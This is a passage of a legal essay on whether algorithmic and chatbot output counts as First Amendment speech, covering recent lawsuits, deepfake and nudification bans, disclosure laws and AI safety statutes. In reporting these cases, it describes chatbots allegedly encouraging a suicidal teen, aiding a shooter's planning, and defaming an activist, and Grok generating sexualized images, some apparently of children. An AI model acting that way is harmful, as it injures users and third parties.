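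These are all early rulings, in which the judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Illinois alleges that TikTok's system uses only data on how people interact with videos, such as what they watch and share, and not the videos' subject matter. If the evidence shows otherwise, the footnote no longer covers that system. The law professors Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, expect almost no algorithms to fit the footnote's description, because every platform moderates content somehow. Zhao answers that removing offensive videos is separate from recommending the remaining ones, and that recommending them may involve no standard of content.

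Zhao's note is also one of the few works to test Benjamin's 2013 article against these cases, and the article is useful to both sides. Benjamin pointed out that cable operators chose channels partly by guessing what customers wanted, and that the Supreme Court protected their choices anyway, which helps TikTok. But he also predicted that courts might one day exclude "outputs that do not reflect human decisionmaking", and Zhao thinks TikTok's feed is such an output. A cable executive who picks a popular channel can hardly avoid forming a view of what is on it, whereas a system that receives only viewing data has no information about the content it selects.

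On the facts Illinois alleges, Zhao's reading seems the better application of Benjamin's test. TikTok could reply, correctly, that its engineers made a human decision when they told the system to keep people watching, and that this decision affects what everyone sees. But the decision concerns the audience's behavior, and it would be the same whatever the videos were about.

A federal appeals court has treated the same company's recommendations as speech and denied it immunity from a lawsuit as a result. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. Section 230, a federal law, usually shields websites from liability for what other people post. As the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* explains, the court reasoned that TikTok's algorithm had turned the users' videos into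 TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't shield.

The two lines of cases are not strictly inconsistent, since the appeals court understood the system to use a child's age and other facts about her as well as her past behavior. Still, a platform now has to be careful about how it describes its software to each court. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, asks whether the Supreme Court will have to resolve this tension.

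### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida was the first to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. The case arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at fourteen after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists wrongful death and product liability among her claims.

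Garcia is a private party, but the First Amendment can still matter in a suit like hers. The Supreme Court has treated a court's award of damages for speech as an act of the state since New York Times v. Sullivan, a 1964 libel case.

According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, and that the decisions protecting the makers of books, films and video games from this kind of lawsuit should protect it too. It could have argued instead, as Benjamin might have, that its staff had shaped what the chatbot said. Its choice is understandable, because calling itself the editor of a chatbot's messages to a suicidal boy would have meant taking responsibility for them in front of a jury.

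On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech so early in the case. She faulted the defendants for not explaining why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Because she left open whether the output is speech, the Associated Press was about right to report that she had rejected the company's free-speech arguments "at least for now" (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*).

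Conway's order is a setback for the idea, which Volokh and his coauthors favor, that courts can rely on listeners' rights without asking who is speaking. She accepted that the listeners had rights but still asked who was speaking.

She drew on Barrett's opinion in *Moody* to do it. A commentator for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) finds that puzzling, because Barrett wrote only for herself and was discussing the sorting of other people's posts. The commentator thinks Conway should have followed the Supreme Court's 2011 decision on video games, which protected them because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue. Chatbots use those devices too, but the makers of a video game usually write or at least approve its dialogue, and nobody at Character Technologies wrote or approved the sentences that Sewell read. Barrett's question about whether a human made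 the choice is more relevant to a chatbot than to the feeds she was writing about.

The company then sought an immediate appeal. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported it in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also supported the appeal, arguing that chatbot output, "far from being the speech of a robot", often reflects human expression, including the user's instructions, and that users have a right to receive the information in any case. The first argument is close to Benjamin's remark that using an algorithm doesn't mean a machine is speaking. Litigants in the AI cases make arguments like his without evidently relying on him.

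Conway declined to send the question to the appeals court, and the parties later settled. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) regrets that the case ended "without a definitive answer" and argues that many chatbot outputs are protected speech.

### The suits against OpenAI and Google

No court seems to have answered Conway's question since, but one may get the chance in a suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University, and the widow of one victim has sued OpenAI in federal court. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused man, a student who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest. She says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT so that someone would learn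 that the police might need to investigate.

OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also invoked the First Amendment, and by mid-October 2026 the widow had responded that free speech does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The motion still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

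Benjamin's test would give OpenAI only limited help here. The company's staff probably had no view on when a student union is busy, so it would be hard to find a human editor behind ChatGPT's answer to that question. OpenAI would have a better claim if the widow attacked a rule its staff had written about what ChatGPT should say. Part of her complaint may not concern speech at all, since a duty to alert someone about a dangerous user need not change any of ChatGPT's answers.

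Florida is also suing OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), so a state judge may reach the speech question first.

The suit against Google has gone further, on different grounds. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that Google's AI tools, including Gemini's predecessor, Bard, falsely called him a child rapist and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her as calling it "a new frontier for defamation law", but she decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents, and the article mentions no argument about whether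 the First Amendment covers a chatbot's words. The latest reports show no further ruling.

Starbuck's theory of fault still bears on Benjamin's test. Public figures who sue for libel generally have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model can't have knowledge in the legal sense, so Starbuck has to attribute actual malice to a person. He alleges, citing the chatbot itself, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. Calvert (2026) discusses this theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

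A chatbot's description of its own design is poor evidence, especially when the same program allegedly made up crimes and attributed them to Starbuck. But if he could prove the claim with better evidence, he would show that people at Google decided what the model should output about him. That would satisfy Benjamin's requirement of a human editorial decision, and it would also be strong evidence of the malice Starbuck must prove to win.

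## What would the test mean for laws on model outputs, deepfakes and AI disclosure?

The chatbot lawsuits seek damages for past injuries, but legislatures have also been writing rules that apply in advance. These rules cover what a model may produce, what people may do with it and what its developer must publish. A judge applying Benjamin's test to such a rule would ask three questions before choosing a level of scrutiny: whether there is a substantive message, whether people made the decisions behind it, and whether the law regulates that message or something else.

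Benjamin stated the general rule and set aside generally applicable laws, such as taxes. The AI statutes came later, so we can only infer how his test would apply to them.

### Rules on what a model may say

Volokh and colleagues mention the example of a state law that forbids language models to discuss climate change. An answer about the climate carries a substantive message and the law targets that message, so First Amendment coverage depends on whether the message can be attributed to a person.

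If the developer has told its model to present the scientific consensus, the law overrides a human decision about content. Benjamin's 2013 rule covers that decision, and because the law singles out a topic, a court would apply strict scrutiny. Even if nobody at the company has ever considered the subject, a ban restricts the company's future decisions. The company could challenge the law after instructing its model to discuss the climate, just as a newspaper that had never mentioned the climate could challenge a ban on climate articles. The lack of a human editor therefore matters less for a ban than for a damages suit, in which a court asks who decided on one past answer. Benjamin doesn't make this argument, but it follows from his focus on editorial decisions.

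A user drafting an essay on climate policy has a different complaint. The state has disabled her tool before she has any edited text for Benjamin's test to cover. Salib's intermediate scrutiny seems too lenient for a law that disables the tool on only one subject. Such a law resembles one that makes word processors reject the word "climate", which would regulate what people write.

The theories differ most when no person counts as the speaker. Austin and Levy hold that machine learning output isn't speech, so the legislature would need only a sensible reason for its ban. Benjamin's test gives the same result if the model is so independent that no person decides anything about its messages. Volokh and his coauthors would still protect the readers, even if the drafters had worded the law to look viewpoint-neutral.

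TechFreedom, Barthold's organization, is more confident than any of these scholars. Its *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026) asserts that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, "trigger and fail strict scrutiny". That claim is probably too strong for sexual companions, since the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny in 2025 when it let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites.

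Minnesota has regulated outputs by banning AI products that "nudify", meaning that they turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on August 1, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued five days before that. By one estimate, its model Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

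A federal judge denied xAI's request to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban on July 31 and again on September 4. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge relied on xAI's delay in suing and on the harm the law addresses. Neither reason settles whether a generated image is speech.

In its brief against xAI, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) said the law "prohibits the tools" behind such images. Wu would welcome that description, because he thinks tools fall outside the First Amendment. It would probably not satisfy Benjamin, since the law identifies the forbidden tools by the pictures they make. xAI could also point to a human decision, since someone at the company chose to offer the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" Grok modes that the brief complains about. If the First Amendment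 covered the images because of that decision, Minnesota would have to justify its law. It would start from a strong position, because xAI has not disputed the state's interest in curbing the images.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video of a real person. When someone makes one and posts it, Benjamin's test is easy to satisfy, because a person has decided what to publish. The remaining dispute is whether an exception to First Amendment protection applies and, if not, what level of scrutiny the law must meet.

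In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California denounced the video. In September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited realistic fake audio or video that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down without having to consider whether AI output is speech. He treated the law as viewpoint discrimination because it still allowed fakes that flattered a candidate, and he applied strict scrutiny.

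California argued that AB 2839 merely extended the old exceptions for defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that in defamation the person harmed sues, while AB 2839 let anyone who received a deepfake sue over content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie or suffered from it, and AB 2839 required neither.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The legislature had cited robocalls that imitated Joe Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But the law failed because California had not shown that narrower measures would be inadequate. For example, it could have banned only false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only the candidates harmed to sue. California also argued under *Moody* that the law's valid applications might outweigh the invalid ones. Mendez answered that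 a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time it is applied.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down too, but under Section 230, the website immunity law, according to The Washington Times (2025). California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, describes briefs from early 2026 on both the Section 230 and First Amendment disputes over AB 2655.

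Minnesota's 2023 election law makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake in the 90 days before an election or a nominating convention with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). Two challenges have so far produced no ruling on whether the law violates the First Amendment. In February 2026, a federal appeals court left it in force because a state legislator suing alongside Kohls had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). Musk's social media company X brought the other suit. The judge put X's constitutional claims on hold (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025), and in December 2025 she found that X had not shown that the law could harm it.

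Minnesota's knowledge requirement makes its law easier to defend than California's, though perhaps not by much. Everyone who makes a campaign advertisement means to influence an election. And in 2012 the Supreme Court protected a man who had knowingly lied about winning the Medal of Honor, so deliberate falsehood does not by itself remove protection.

Laws on intimate images have better prospects. A commentator on MPR News (2026) expected Minnesota's nudification ban to be much easier to defend than California's election law, which restricted political speech. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also avoids most of the faults that Mendez found, and it would not cover Kohls's video. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the victim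 is an adult, publication is a crime only if the image does not involve a matter of public concern and the publisher intended or caused harm.

Mei argues that AI-made intimate images are nonetheless largely protected, because they do not fit easily into exceptions such as obscenity. But a law restricting protected speech can still survive strict scrutiny, and Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images on that basis in 2020. Privacy is part of the argument for such bans, and it applies less clearly to fakes, which reveal nothing true about the victim. The humiliation is much the same, though, and a convincing fake also conveys a false claim about a person, as libel does.

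The act's duty on platforms is easier to challenge. Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and that deadline gives them good reason to delete lawful images too. Under *Moody*, a platform's choice of which posts to carry can also be its own expression.

### Labels and notices

Some laws require a company to add a message without changing its existing one. Lawyers call this compelled disclosure, and it raises a First Amendment issue because freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak.

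Courts are more lenient when the speech is commercial. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that under the resulting standard, a required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably relate to a substantial government interest, and not be unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most laws they review under *Zauderer*. If the standard does not apply, the law must pass either *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test for commercial speech, or strict scrutiny.

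*Zauderer* has become harder to rely on. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centers because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit applied it in 2019 to a warning about cell phone radiation, but later struck down cancer warnings that scientists disagreed about.

Benjamin's test adds little on the compelled words themselves, because a person at the company writes or approves them, and the First Amendment therefore covers them whatever the status of the model's output. The test matters more for the material being labeled. *Zauderer* fits well if a chatbot's answer is nobody's speech, since the label is then like one on an ordinary product, but a label on somebody's satire changes the satire.

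AB 2839, the law at issue in Kohls's case, exempted parody only if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated, in type so large that the notice would often have filled the screen. Mendez applied strict scrutiny to this requirement and wrote that the notice "would kill the joke". California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of large image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden mark in the output and to offer users a visible one. Satirists have a much weaker objection to this law because the user decides whether the audience sees a label.

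California's chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must give notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. The case for applying *Zauderer* to this notice is strong because the notice is true, short and closely tied to the company's product. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The suggestion to take a break is advice, so that part of the reminder is harder to defend as purely factual.

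Benjamin and his opponents on the listeners' side have different reasons to favor disclosure. Benjamin's comes from *Algorithms and Speech*, where he doubted that the First Amendment covers hidden editing. If a developer secretly instructs its model to speak well of one senator, users can't recognize the slant as the company's message. On this tentative view, the company might have no First Amendment claim to the slant until it disclosed it. A law requiring disclosure would then take away little that the First Amendment protects. Benjamin doesn't draw this conclusion about disclosure laws, and a court might still treat the required statement as compelled speech.

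Volokh and colleagues base their argument on the audience's interests. They write that "perhaps some disclosure requirements may be constitutional" because AI speech is special, and that giving listeners more information may suit a right that exists for the listeners' sake. This is sensible, but they cite *Zauderer* in support, and elsewhere in the article they see little reason to treat AI output as commercial speech unless it is connected with advertising. They therefore give a reason to uphold labels without showing that *Zauderer*'s lenient standard applies. A disclosure may also harm the audience, as it would have harmed Kohls's viewers.

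### Reports on training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a summary of its training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). They include the data's owner or source, how much data there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

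xAI sued just before the law took effect, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare products. But he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and so he applied *Central Hudson*. He also warned that xAI might yet have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

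The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question given that the law lists twelve open-ended topics. Nine days before the argument, the court had paused some of California's climate reporting rules. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, companies must still report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now the state can't make them report indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. A list of data sources seems closer to a report of a company's own emissions than to a forecast of financial risk, though the judges hearing xAI's case may disagree.

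If a developer edits by choosing training data, as Barthold believes, xAI's position improves, because a state has little right to make an editor explain her choices. But that argument conflicts with xAI's trade secret claim, in which it told the court that even a partial account of its sources could help its rivals. If the choice of data must stay secret, it is hard to call it a message to Grok's users, and Benjamin's doubt about hidden editing applies directly. xAI could answer that users see the choice reflected in Grok's output, as readers see an editor's judgment in her newspaper, but few users could infer a dataset from an answer.

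The Knight First Amendment Institute takes the listeners' side in its brief to the court, which it summarizes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that transparency laws can help users make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". Volokh and his coauthors had suggested a similar reason three years earlier.

### Safety laws aimed at developers

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

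Laws that require a company to test a model or admit an auditor don't change any message, so Benjamin's main rule doesn't apply to them. His statement about general laws doesn't quite apply either, because these laws bind only a few AI companies. They come closest to his tentative limit on coverage for laws that single out speakers without regulating their speech. The obstacle to applying that limit is still the 1983 decision on Minnesota's newspaper tax. The tax exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. The heaviest duties in SB 53 likewise fall on a few large companies, those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

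SB 53 only partly resembles Minnesota's tax on ink and paper used for publications, which only publishers could owe. SB 53 covers companies based on their revenue and the computing power used to train their general-purpose models, and it applies even if customers use a model only to write software or run laboratory equipment.

A court could also avoid deciding whether Benjamin's limit is good law. In January 2025, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to the federal law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or see it banned. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about data collection was unrelated to the content of the videos, and it upheld the law. A testing or audit rule aimed at catastrophic accidents would have a good chance of passing the same review.

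The publishing duties are at greater risk, because they compel speech. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products pose to children, reasoning that it required them to give opinions about harmful content. A developer could raise the same objection to describing catastrophic risks. California could answer that SB 53 leaves each company to write its own framework. In a 2024 case about social media companies, the same court suggested that a state may require a business to disclose policies it already has.

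Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI would undo transparency duties across the country. Testing and auditing requirements would be less vulnerable to challenge if they didn't judge a model's opinions. An auditor who checks whether a company ran the tests it promised is examining conduct. If the auditor could fail a model for one-sided answers about immigration, the state would be regulating messages and would have to justify the audit as it would a direct ban on those answers.
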